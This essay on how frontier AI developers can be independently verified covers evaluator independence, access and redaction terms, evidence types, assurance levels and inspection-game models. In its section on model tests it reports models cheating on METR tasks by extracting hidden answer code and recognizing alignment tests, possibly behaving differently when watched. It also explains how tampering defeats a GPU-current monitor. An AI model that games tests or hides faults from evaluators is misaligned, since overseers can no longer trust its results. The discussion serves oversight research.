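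These conditions allow a developer to pay its evaluator, so Anthropic's direct funding of Accenture doesn't break them if the fee is fixed. The joint business group is much harder to reconcile with them, unless "significant" is read very generously. The ban on rewards that depend on findings needs careful drafting. A developer can pay a flat fee and still decide whether to renew, so an evaluator could lose its next contract over a critical report. A clause based on the letter should therefore cover renewals and sales of other services.

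Accenture's size counts in its favor, because a large firm with many clients can survive losing one more easily than a small evaluator can. But the history of accounting suggests that size isn't enough. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) cites Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts, and overlooked signs of fraud. US law has since restricted the other services that auditors can sell to companies they audit. AI agreements could copy that restriction without waiting for a technical standard.

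Individuals can also have conflicts. Koivula and Tlaie note that evaluators who once worked for a developer may still own shares in it, and that others may hope to work there. An agreement can require evaluators to disclose their shareholdings and to wait a set period, such as a year, before joining a developer they have evaluated. Governments have conflicts too. For example, the Pentagon buys AI from the same developers that CAISI tests.

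### Who can dismiss the verifier

Under Gujarat's new terms, a plant could not replace its auditor to get a better report. An AI developer can usually put pressure on an evaluator without dismissing it, by letting the contract lapse or offering worse terms next time. According to NPR, SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed to five business days with OpenAI's Astra model before release but got four. A standard that several evaluators have adopted says that at least 20 business days are often necessary. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power".

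Exclusivity would weaken evaluators further. Developers and evaluators have discussed barring evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. The rule is meant to stop trade secrets from leaking, and it is reasonable if it applies to individual employees. If it applied to whole organizations, a small evaluator could end up financially dependent on a single client. Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture isn't exclusive on either side, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation*.

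A developer can also dismiss employees who talk to the verifier. OpenAI fired three people in October for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. CNBC reports that two of them believe they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. A clause listing what staff may tell the verifier would have made such a dispute less likely.

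A clause on dismissal could read as follows, with illustrative numbers:

> The verifier will serve one three-year term. The developer may end the term early only for a serious breach of security or confidentiality, and only if the independent board committee and the national testing body both agree. The developer will publish the reason within 14 days.

The single term matters more than the restriction on dismissal because it removes the verifier's hope of renewal. But the verifier also leaves just as it has come to know the company well, and with so few evaluators, a replacement may be hard to find. Accountants have debated the same issue. Three former chairmen of the US Securities and Exchange Commission testified in favor of making companies change auditors regularly, but Congress did not require it.

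### Do only insiders have the skill?

A common objection is that strict independence rules would leave only unqualified verifiers, because the people who understand advanced models work for developers or close to them. This is partly right. *Independent Evaluations*, from the US Commerce Department's telecommunications and information agency, NTIA, described companies' internal evaluations as more mature and robust than independent ones. The agency still concluded that self-assessment was unlikely to be enough, partly because people may be more forgiving when they evaluate themselves.

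Different checks also need different skills. An ordinary auditing firm could count the gaps in monitoring records, but testing whether a model could help someone make a pathogen requires biologists, and SecureBio may have better-suited ones than a developer does. Even the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, accepts in its *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) that outsiders can supplement developers' expertise. Someone who learned the work at a developer can also do it elsewhere. Miles Brundage, for example, led policy research at OpenAI before starting AVERI, an institute that promotes AI auditing.

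The shortage of people is a more serious problem. METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, according to CNBC. Vals AI, a for-profit evaluator, grew from eight employees to about 30 in 2026 and raised $40 million. If every signatory of the Accord wants a thorough audit in early 2027, evaluators this size can't meet the demand alone. That may justify an exception for a firm like Accenture, provided it discloses its other business and the contract sets an end date. The exception should be temporary because more people can be trained as evaluators, given time and money.

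The table compares four kinds of verifier. None does well on every row, which is a reason to use more than one.

| | Government staff (CAISI) | Nonprofit (METR) | Commercial auditor (Accenture) | Board committee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects it | The government, if the developer signs | The developer, by invitation | The developer | Whoever appoints the directors |
| Who pays | Taxpayers | Donors | The developer | The developer |
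| Other business | The government may also be a customer | Free access to models and computing | Joint sales and use of the developer's products | Directors may hold shares |
| Who can end its work | Political leaders, or the developer if the agreement is voluntary | The developer, by withdrawing access | The developer, by ending or not renewing the contract | Whoever can remove the directors |
| Main strength in skills | Testing for national security risks | Testing models and investigating incidents | Supplying large teams and knowledge of business use | Making managers fix problems |

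### Pools, licenses and assignment

Koivula and Tlaie propose a common fund that would choose evaluators and pay them. Each leading developer might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million per company in 2025 by their estimate. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, set minimum qualifications and rotate evaluators after a fixed period. Accreditation bodies would later certify evaluators against agreed standards. Anthropic's planned $1 billion over five years averages $200 million a year, four times the top of that range, so the sums are affordable. The proposal is weakest at the start, because Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, which developers run, convene the founding members and supply the first money. The fund's charter would have to keep contributors out of decisions about who evaluates whom.

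Fathom, a policy nonprofit, prefers that governments license "independent verification organizations" to test whether developers meet safety criteria. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, includes this idea, and California has enacted a framework for such organizations and a registry of AI auditors. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the California bills. Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, told CNBC that without government oversight, evaluators that depend on developers for revenue might "start rubber-stamping stuff".

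Gujarat's old audit system is a reason to doubt that licensing alone would prevent this. Every auditor had a certificate from the regulator and could lose it for lying. A license keeps out unqualified firms, but if developers still choose among the licensed ones, they can pick the most lenient. The regulator would have to check the evaluators' work and actually withdraw licenses, or take the choice away from developers.

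Because there are so few evaluators, one could be chosen from a shortlist. A public body or fund would name three qualified evaluators without conflicts of interest, the developer could reject one for a stated reason, and a random draw would choose between the other two. The fund would pay the evaluator a flat fee, and a different evaluator would repeat a sample of the factual checks. The developer would keep some protection against an evaluator it had good reason to distrust, but could no longer choose one for its leniency.

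Nobody will build such a system by 31 December. In the meantime, a company can have its independent directors, rather than its managers, choose the auditor, and can disclose the fee and any other business it does with the auditor.

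## What the verifier may see and publish

Even an independent verifier can't inform the public if the developer withholds records or blocks its report. Access terms determine what the verifier learns, and publication terms how much of that it can disclose. A developer can allow broad access but restrict publication, or the reverse, so the parties need to negotiate the two separately.

OpenAI offered this mixture in the summer of 2026. METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each sent a researcher to OpenAI for three weeks to study how it monitors its models. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the two had access to internal code, documents and some technical staff, but they were escorted on site and their OpenAI laptops never left the premises. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received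 a broad summary that OpenAI could redact. METR and Redwood could not independently disclose the redactions, so readers of the summary could not tell whether anything important was missing.

### How a veto can cancel out deep access

Suppose 30 of 100 new models have a serious flaw. A verifier with shallow access, perhaps a week of testing through the customer interface, finds 12 of the 30 and publishes every result. A verifier with deep access finds 27, but developers can veto its reports and they block every one that describes a flaw. The public hears about 12 flawed models from the shallow verifier and none from the deep one, which publishes 73 clean reports and nothing on the other 27 models.

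Readers could still identify the flawed models if they knew that the deep verifier had examined all 100, because every missing report would point to a problem. A veto therefore hides flaws best when nobody knows that an evaluation took place, or when reports go missing for innocent reasons often enough to explain any one absence. A verifier's right to say "we examined this model and the developer blocked our report" is so valuable because the statement removes most of what a developer gains by using the veto, without revealing any trade secret.

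Partial editing is harder to spot than a blocked report. If a developer deletes the three worst of ten findings, the report still looks complete, and readers may trust it more than a report from a verifier who had less access.

Deep access still helps the developer fix the problems a verifier finds, even if the developer can veto publication, and sometimes that is all the parties want. But the developer can't fairly present such a review to the public as evidence that its models are safe.

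Shallow access has serious limits too. Apollo Research points out in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that outsiders have usually tested a model's final version shortly before release, but some of the worst risks may arise long before then, while the company is using the model internally. Many risks also depend on a company's monitoring and procedures as much as on the model, and nobody can test those from outside.

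Charnock and colleagues divide access into access to the model, information and time. Negotiators tend to overlook time. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack initially had two days on site at OpenAI, and six in total after two more invitations. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. An agreement that opens every record for six days may give less real access than one that opens a tenth of the records for three months.

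### METR's earlier terms

OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's August 2025 report on GPT-5. METR disclosed this requirement, so readers could discount the report accordingly, but they couldn't know what METR would have written without it.

Anthropic gave METR both the redacted and unredacted drafts of a risk report, and METR obtained more non-public evidence on request. METR (2025) compared the redactions with Anthropic's public reasons for them and found the redactions justified on balance. A reviewer who has both versions can check whether a passage removed for security reasons really concerns security, which an outsider can't do. The company needs to state its criteria before it starts redacting, because otherwise it can invent a reason to fit each deletion.

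A company could also show the reviewer one document and publish another. When METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, it expected Anthropic to make the public version consistent with the document METR had read. METR (2026) promised to publish an updated review if any changes materially affected its opinions, which gives Anthropic a reason not to soften the public version.

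Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a METR exercise in February and March 2026 and gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) opens with a sentence stating that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, none of the companies had redacted anything important to METR's conclusions. This statement places almost no burden on the companies, and a similar one would have helped readers of the OpenAI pilot that summer.

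When several companies take part in one exercise, the right to withdraw can matter as much as the right to redact. If a company can leave before publication and nobody may mention that it took part, it can veto publication of its own results. The final report would then cover only the companies that were happy with what the verifier found, and readers would assume that no others had taken part. A contract can allow companies to withdraw but require the report to list every company that began the exercise.

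### Two pledges of employee-level access

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in a September 2026 essay that AI companies bring outside evaluators into their offices, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. On 12 September, Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that he promised evaluators "employee-like access" to internal systems.

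"Employee-like" access is vague because access varies between employees. A salesperson at OpenAI, for example, presumably can't read its training code. In October, METR suggested a more useful standard, asking for access "comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would typically have" (quoted in Mother Jones). A verifier can apply this by finding such an employee and comparing that person's permissions with its own.

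Reuters reported in mid-October that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. According to CNA, a person familiar with Anthropic's talks said the company became more open as the talks went on. Anthropic announced its terms with METR on 15 October, the day after METR publicly asked developers for private staff interviews, timely publication and openness about limits on access. OpenAI announced its four agreements on 16 November.

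The table lists the main terms. The terms for Transluce come from its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and some of the terms for Apollo come from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Zvi quotes OpenAI's description of the other two at length.

| Agreement | Scope and length | Access to systems and staff | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first tier (SecureBio) | Narrow investigations; SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report | Limited | Needs Anthropic's approval |
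| Anthropic, second tier | Broader than the first | More information than the first | No approval needed; evaluators may publicly dispute redactions |
| Anthropic, third tier (METR) | Six staff assess risks, incidents and safety practices | Similar to Anthropic's own risk assessment teams; Anthropic encourages employees to talk to METR | No veto; narrowly defined redactions, which METR may publicly dispute |
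| OpenAI and Apollo | Six staff for four months; whether models subvert safeguards, and whether anyone would notice | Agreed models, records and periods; OpenAI picks the interviewees, and Apollo may suggest names | Two reports; OpenAI may request redactions, but not because a finding is unfavorable; employees' information needs attestation or independent proof |
| OpenAI and METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a second study of monitoring awaits agreement | Saved versions of the model, training records and monitoring records from that run | METR sets priorities within the agreed scope; OpenAI's general rules on publication cover all embedded assessments |
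| OpenAI and Transluce | Six weeks; the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | A handful of models with raw reasoning, selected tests and records; OpenAI approves Transluce's staff and any extra access | Transluce has editorial control; OpenAI may request redactions; no results on internal-only models |
| OpenAI and Goodfire | Studying models' internal workings to monitor and debug training | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers; Goodfire will also publish findings |

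In a reinforcement learning run, a developer trains a model by rewarding it for successful work. Models can learn to cheat to get the reward, so it makes sense for METR to study large runs.

### Clauses that deserve a second look

It isn't clear whether Anthropic's three excluded categories limit what METR can see or only what it can publish. CNA reported that customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture would "remain off limits". An earlier CNA story, *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, listed nearly the same categories as grounds for redaction. If METR can read about a model's architecture but not publish it, METR can still tell the public whether it found anything worrying there. Without that access, it might miss a new design that made a model's reasoning harder to monitor. A contract should list what the verifier may not see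 separately from what it may not publish, and the first list should be shorter.

UA.News reports that Anthropic compared its arrangement with METR to the inspectors whom regulators place permanently inside the largest banks. The access may be similar, but METR is at Anthropic by invitation, whereas a bank can't remove its inspectors if it dislikes their report.

Some of the strictest terms at OpenAI restrict conversations with staff. Apollo can interview only people whom OpenAI has authorized. If anyone else approaches its team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to NPR. Employees therefore can't report problems in confidence through Apollo. After the October firings, OpenAI's staff may be especially cautious anyway.

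Apollo also needs OpenAI's attestation, or its own proof, before it publishes what employees tell it. This rule is easier to justify, because employees can be wrong or repeat rumors. But Apollo has to tell OpenAI what it wants confirmed, and if only three people knew the fact, OpenAI can easily guess who talked. Apollo could reduce this risk by submitting questions in batches and including some it already knows the answers to. A deadline for OpenAI's answer would also help, because without one OpenAI could put off answering until the report was out.

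Transluce may not publish anything about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although it will test at least one. This is probably the restriction that harms the public most. The models in the Hugging Face attack were being tested inside OpenAI at the time, and a company's most capable models are often those it hasn't released. Transluce did secure a partial remedy. Its complete, unredacted findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's nonprofit, which can act on a bad result even if the public never hears of it.

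Transluce can also take disputes over access or redactions to that committee, and it will publish what access it requested and what OpenAI refused. Publishing refusals discourages unreasonable ones without letting an outsider overrule the company.

### Do OpenAI's terms keep Altman's promise?

The four evaluators do not have the same access as employees. Transluce describes its own agreement as "not comparable" to employee-level or employee-like access. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. Those messages would help evaluators check whether engineers had raised a concern before an incident and what their managers did about it.

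The scope is also narrow. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's study would be "less expansive" than the one METR had proposed. Zvi objects that none of the four evaluators will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. For an agreement about verification, this is a bigger omission than leaving out Slack, because the evaluators will mostly assess models and the tests that OpenAI runs on them.

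OpenAI replied to NPR that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators over time. It also said evaluators can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside assessors, argued that the assessors will have deep access to the tools and models that matter most for judging key safety claims. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out protocols for resolving disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and deciding when to publish.

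Starting small is reasonable when a company has never run such a program. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow their pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027, which would be a good test of whether access widens. But standards were also missing in September, when Altman made the pledge, so their absence doesn't explain why OpenAI has offered less than he promised. A public timetable for reaching employee-level access would be more convincing.

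Anthropic has given METR broader terms than OpenAI has given any evaluator, but Anthropic has given those terms to no other evaluator. SecureBio needs Anthropic's permission to publish at all. Apollo and Transluce have better publication terms with OpenAI than SecureBio has with Anthropic.

Apollo had argued in September that meaningful testing required the same access as an employee. In November it accepted less and called the pilot an ambitious first step, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that researchers at Nightingale have since warned that the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definite finding. If that happens, Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work will be very important, because it could then report, for example, that it was unable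 to determine something because OpenAI withheld the training records. Reporting only that it found no evidence of subversion would be misleading if Apollo had never been able to look for it.

### What developers have reason to keep secret

Developers worry most about trade secrets, and the concern is serious. A training method that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop might be short enough to describe in a paragraph. An evaluator who learns it at one company will still know it when she visits the next, and could reveal it without meaning to.

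The public shares some of this interest in secrecy. A report explaining how a company had made AI research much faster would help rivals do the same, including those with weaker safeguards. Anthropic gave a similar reason for its redactions in November. Those redactions also protect its commercial lead, and outsiders can't tell which motive mattered more.

Security justifies some delays in publishing, since details of an unfixed flaw can help attackers, and models later trained on the text might learn how to exploit it. According to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI's September principles for outside assessors include time to fix findings before publication. The agreement should limit that time, since a developer that controls when a fix is finished could otherwise delay the report indefinitely. The delay should apply only to flaws that someone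 could exploit, because waiting doesn't make other findings, such as managers ignoring a warning, safer to publish.

Customer data is the easiest to justify withholding, because the customers never agreed to the inspection. Verifiers can often work with records after the developer has removed names and content. Legal advice also deserves protection, since a company that shares it with outsiders may lose the right to keep it out of court. But a developer could misuse this exception by copying a lawyer into every discussion of an incident, so the clause should protect the legal advice but not the facts discussed with lawyers.

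A person familiar with past evaluations told Reuters that the same information can be both a trade secret and the best evidence of danger. A list of categories cannot remove that conflict and can only establish who decides and what readers learn about the decision.

### A model clause on redactions

The clause below assumes that the verifier has already seen the evidence. The time limits are illustrative.

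> The developer may remove from the verifier's report only customers' data, legal advice, and technical detail that would help a competitor build more capable models or an attacker exploit an unfixed flaw. The developer may not remove a conclusion, or remove anything for being unfavorable. It will mark each removal and give its reason within 14 days. Details of a flaw may stay out until the developer fixes it or 90 days pass, whichever comes first. The verifier may then publish the report and state which conclusions depend on removed evidence, how heavily, and whether it accepts the developer's reason. The independent board committee and the national testing body will receive the full report except for customers' data and legal advice. If the verifier disputes a removal, a referee whom both sides named in advance will decide within 21 days.

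METR's investigation of how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research is a hard test for this clause. METR found that AI capabilities were advancing roughly twice as fast as before (plausible range about 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the acceleration. But according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative for its conclusions about risk. The removed material included the analysis of bottlenecks that might slow further progress, as Zvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

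Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from that report, which went well beyond the "narrowly defined" redactions it had announced three weeks earlier. METR had been working for months, so the parties may have agreed on those terms before the October announcement. METR could still publish its main conclusions, disclose that redactions affected them, and list the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. A wide redaction right doesn't always do much harm. Anthropic had the same right over a companion review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), but METR was able to describe every redaction important to its conclusions.

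Under the model clause, the public version of the larger report might look much the same. Details of how Anthropic speeds up its research would help a competitor, so a referee would probably uphold many of the removals. Some of the bottleneck analysis might stay in, because saying that progress hasn't yet slowed helps a rival less than describing how the company avoided a slowdown. The larger change would be letting the board committee and the government's testers read the evidence. Developers may worry that officials would leak it or use it in a lawsuit, so the clause would also need a confidentiality agreement.

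The clause works less well when describing a removed passage reveals the secret. METR found that some of Anthropic's redactions were hard to describe clearly without revealing what they covered. If a report mentions "a removed passage on a training method that halves costs", a rival learns that such a method exists. The verifier would have to use a vaguer description, such as "this conclusion depends heavily on technical evidence that we cannot describe".

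A conclusion can also be valuable to rivals. A company that learns AI has doubled a competitor's rate of progress might decide to spend billions on the same approach. The clause doesn't let a developer remove the conclusion for that reason, and it shouldn't, because the verifier needs to be able to report the danger it was hired to assess. The verifier could report a range instead of an exact figure, as METR did.

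Readers would still have to trust METR's interpretation, which could be wrong even if METR is honest. Much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were significantly uncertain about what it meant. When a conclusion depends on such evidence, the agreement should let a second verifier read the same material under the same confidentiality terms and publish its own conclusion. If the two disagreed, the public would learn how uncertain the finding was without seeing the confidential evidence.

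## How much checking is enough

A verifier with good access still has to decide what to look at and how often. Checking takes time and money on both sides, so the parties nearly always accept some uncertainty. How much they should accept depends on how far the evidence relies on the developer's word and on what the developer could gain by cheating.

### Seven kinds of evidence

An attestation relies entirely on the developer's word, but it commits the company to a specific factual claim. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes how METR sent Anthropic an "assurance checklist" of assumptions that its assessment depended on and asked the company to confirm them. METR also asked whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report. An attestation can be false because the company is lying or because it is mistaken. For example, before the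 Hugging Face attack, a manager who believed that OpenAI's monitors covered every test could have attested to it in good faith.

Developers often write internal documents before they know that a verifier will read them, which makes an old memo better evidence than a report prepared for the review. Anthropic, for example, gave METR its stress-testing team's draft critique of the company's risk report. Documents can establish what a company planned and how it reasoned, but not whether anyone followed the plan or how a model behaves unobserved. After reading all the documents, METR still thought that Claude Opus 4 could be reasoning about harmful goals in ways that Anthropic's tests would miss, though it considered this unlikely.

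Staff interviews can show how a policy works in practice, such as who really decides when a safety team objects to a release. They draw on individual employees' accounts instead of the company's official one, and employees interviewed separately may contradict each other. Baker, Kulp and colleagues warn in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) that the value of interviews depends on how well the people involved in a violation can lie. Interviews are also weaker when the developer picks the interviewees.

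Software writes logs as events happen, so they are harder to slant than a memo, and a verifier can sample thousands of them. But the developer controls the software and can edit or omit logs, so a verifier should compare them with a separate record, such as a list of computing jobs.

A verifier that tests a model produces its own evidence but still depends on the developer to supply the right model, since the developer could submit a well-behaved version and release another. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) suggests that auditors build a statistical signature of the model they test and check whether the model customers use matches it.

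Computing records show how many chips ran and for how long. If a developer's declared projects account for only 80% of its chip-hours, the verifier can ask about the other 20%. The records can thus reveal a training run that is missing from every document and log. They are most convincing when a cloud company keeps them for billing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates such records as usable now, but they don't cover chips in a developer's own data centers, and no single provider sees all the work that a developer splits among several.

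Hardware-based proofs rely least on the developer's word. Some use security features inside the chip to sign a record of what it ran. A valid signature identifies the signer, but *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) points out that someone who compromises the signing system can produce valid records for a corrupted training run. Others use sensors that the verifier owns. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a current probe to the power supply of one GPU, the kind of chip that trains and runs AI models. He recorded the current while the chip idled and while it did its declared work of answering queries, then fitted a detector to flag anything that looked different. The detector caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among the queries, typically within three seconds.

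The sensor can still give misleading results if the developer tampers with the reference recording. When the recording left out idling, the detector raised an alarm almost constantly on an idle chip, so the verifier would have noticed the mistake. But when Kimpson added about 90 seconds of training to the half hour of recordings that set the alarm threshold, the detector missed one kind of hidden training completely and gave no sign of a fault. The verifier should therefore control what runs while it makes the reference recording. Kimpson used one chip and a small model, and did not test an operator who kept adjusting their methods to evade the detector.

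More ambitious hardware is years away. Ansari cites an estimate that meters built into chips would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to become widespread. For now, an agreement has to rely mostly on people, records and model tests.

### When a model recognizes a test

Model tests can give unreliable results even if the developer is honest. METR tried to measure the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning how long a human would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The model often cheated, for instance by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer. Counting the cheating as failure gave a time horizon of about 11 hours, and counting it as success gave more than 270 hours. METR did not consider either figure robust. An agreement that ties an obligation to a test score needs to specify beforehand how to count cheating.

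A test can also understate what a model can do. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites a British government test of hacking ability in which a tenfold increase in the model's computing budget improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the largest budget. If a developer cites a low score from a test with a small computing budget, the score may reflect that budget rather than the model's ability.

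The hardest problem is that models can often tell when someone is testing them, and may behave differently as a result. When Apollo tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately underperform, the model answered nearly everything correctly. But according to OpenAI, its written reasoning in 52% of samples showed signs that it recognized a test of its alignment. The model may have behaved well out of honesty or because it recognized the test.

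The evidence on how much models change their behavior when they recognize a test is mixed. *SayDo* (2026), a safety benchmark for models that control robots, found that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of episodes in which it suspected a test and 39% of the others. This is only a correlation, and the researchers did not find that suspicion systematically influenced outcomes. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites one experiment in which adding or removing such suspicions from a model's reasoning changed how often it acted covertly, and another in which this had little effect on answers. Tests can also make a model look less safe than it is. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) notes that a model may behave badly because it has realized that actions in a simulation have no consequences.

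*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that one outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognize the test. An agreement should let evaluators decline in such cases, because an evaluator that must choose between "pass" and "fail" will probably choose "pass" when it sees nothing wrong.

Verifiers with access to a model's internals can partly correct for a model that behaves differently when tested. Hua and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed*, trained a model to do this, then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved during tests as it would with real users. Nobody knows how reliably this works on a model that learned to recognize tests by itself. METR warns that if future models show far fewer faults, they may only have become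 better at hiding them, and that a verifier can't rule this out without deep access to the developer's internal systems.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how confident an auditor can be in its conclusion. The levels do not measure how safe a company is, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that its safeguards are poor. The costs below are Brundage and colleagues' loose estimates.

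| Level | Time and cost | Main evidence | What it can find | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Tests through an interface, some documents, company statements | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in documents | Undisclosed models; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Repeats of the company's own tests, sampled logs, interviews in several departments | Negligence; ignored policies; cherry-picked results | Problems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud |
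| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Full access to models, continuous monitoring, computing records, a right to examine anything | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion among several parties |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Hardware proofs, surprise inspections, several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden runs | Entirely new ways to cheat |

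Higher levels also protect against what Brundage and colleagues call abstraction errors, in which an auditor draws a wrong conclusion about a company from correct findings about one part of it. For example, an auditor may find that a company's main product is well controlled but miss that employees use a more capable internal model with fewer safeguards. The company may also give the product a new tool after the audit, so that the findings no longer apply.

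"Frontier AI Auditing" recommends AI Assurance Level 1 (AAL-1) as a minimum for advanced AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. The paper, published in January 2026, suggests that AAL-3 might be possible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027 if serious investment began soon. METR's arrangement at Anthropic looks closest to AAL-2. It gives METR more access than that level requires in some respects, but no general right to examine whatever it chooses.

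The December timetable for the White House Accord doesn't specify an assurance level, so three weeks of testing through an interface would satisfy it. Adding "to at least AAL-2" would rule that out and require the auditor to check some of the company's claims against direct evidence.

### How often to inspect

Suppose a developer could gain *g* by breaking a promise, for example, by skipping a month of safety tests to release a model before a rival. The verifier inspects with probability *a*. If there is a breach, an inspection finds it with probability *d* (the detection probability), and the developer then pays a penalty *P*.

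The chance that the developer pays is *a* × *d*, so the breach costs it *a* × *d* × *P* on average. If it keeps the gain either way, the breach is worth *g* − *a* × *d* × *P*. Compliance is worth zero by comparison, so a company that cares only about money on average will comply when

a × d × P ≥ g, which means a ≥ g / (d × P).

The figures in this table are illustrative.

| Gain *g* | Detection probability *d* | Penalty *P* | Lowest inspection probability *a* |
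|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | 0.6 | $200 million | 0.42 |
| $50 million | 0.3 | $200 million | 0.83 |
| $50 million | 0.3 | $100 million | 1.67, which is impossible |

If inspections are half as good, the verifier has to inspect twice as often. If the penalty is also halved, even an inspection that is certain to happen won't deter the breach. A party that can't negotiate a larger penalty should therefore focus on access and skill, which raise *d*.

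The penalty includes anything else the developer loses when the breach comes out, such as customers. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives a similar condition for companies that handle personal data, in which the penalty is a fine plus other losses, and describes detection as more effective than the fine. This makes sense because better detection makes all of these losses more likely, whereas a larger fine increases only one of them.

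### When the verifier counts its own costs

So far we have assumed that the verifier inspects at a fixed rate, whatever happens. A real verifier has a budget and would rather not inspect companies that behave well. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys models in which both the verifier and the inspected party act strategically. The field grew out of arms control in the 1960s.

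If the verifier always inspects, the developer complies, and the verifier is tempted to save money by stopping. Once it stops, the developer is tempted to cheat, which makes inspection worthwhile again. The only stable outcome is for the verifier to inspect at random and the developer to cheat at random, each at a rate that leaves the other with no reason to change.

Rauhut and Junker (2009), in *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, derive those rates for inspections that always find a breach. Allowing for imperfect detection takes one more step. Let an inspection cost the verifier *k*, and let catching a breach be worth *r* to it. If developers breach with probability *s*, an inspection brings the verifier *s* × *d* × *r* on average. The verifier is indifferent when this equals *k*, and the developer is indifferent when the expected penalty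 equals its gain, so

s = k / (d × r) and a = g / (d × P).

The penalty appears only in the formula for inspections. With *k* = $1 million, *r* = $20 million and the values in the first row of the table above, developers breach about 8% of the time and the verifier inspects 42% of the time. If the penalty doubles to $400 million, the verifier can inspect half as often, at 21%, and the breach rate stays at 8%. Halving the cost of an inspection instead cuts breaches to about 4%. Tsebelis (1990) made the general argument in *Penalty has no Impact on Crime*.

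People do not behave quite as the model predicts. Rauhut and Junker had 196 people play a game in which some could steal and others could pay to inspect them. In theory, raising the penalty from 6 points to 25 should have cut inspections from 83% to 20% and left theft at 50%. In fact both fell, theft more strongly. *Does Punishment Matter?* (Pradiptyo 2007) also found that severity may affect offending once the model's payoffs are more realistic. So higher penalties probably deter some breaches, but a verifier may still respond to them by cutting its inspection budget.

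An agreement can fix the inspection rate in its text so that the verifier is not free to cut back when everyone complies. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) shows that a verifier that binds itself by credibly announcing its strategy can induce full compliance. Announcing the rate also helps because people don't seem to work it out for themselves. In an experiment with 675 people, reported in *Opening the Black Box* (Friehe, Hippel and Langenbach, 2026), enforcers checked more when deliberately chosen penalties were higher, but potential offenders did not expect them to.

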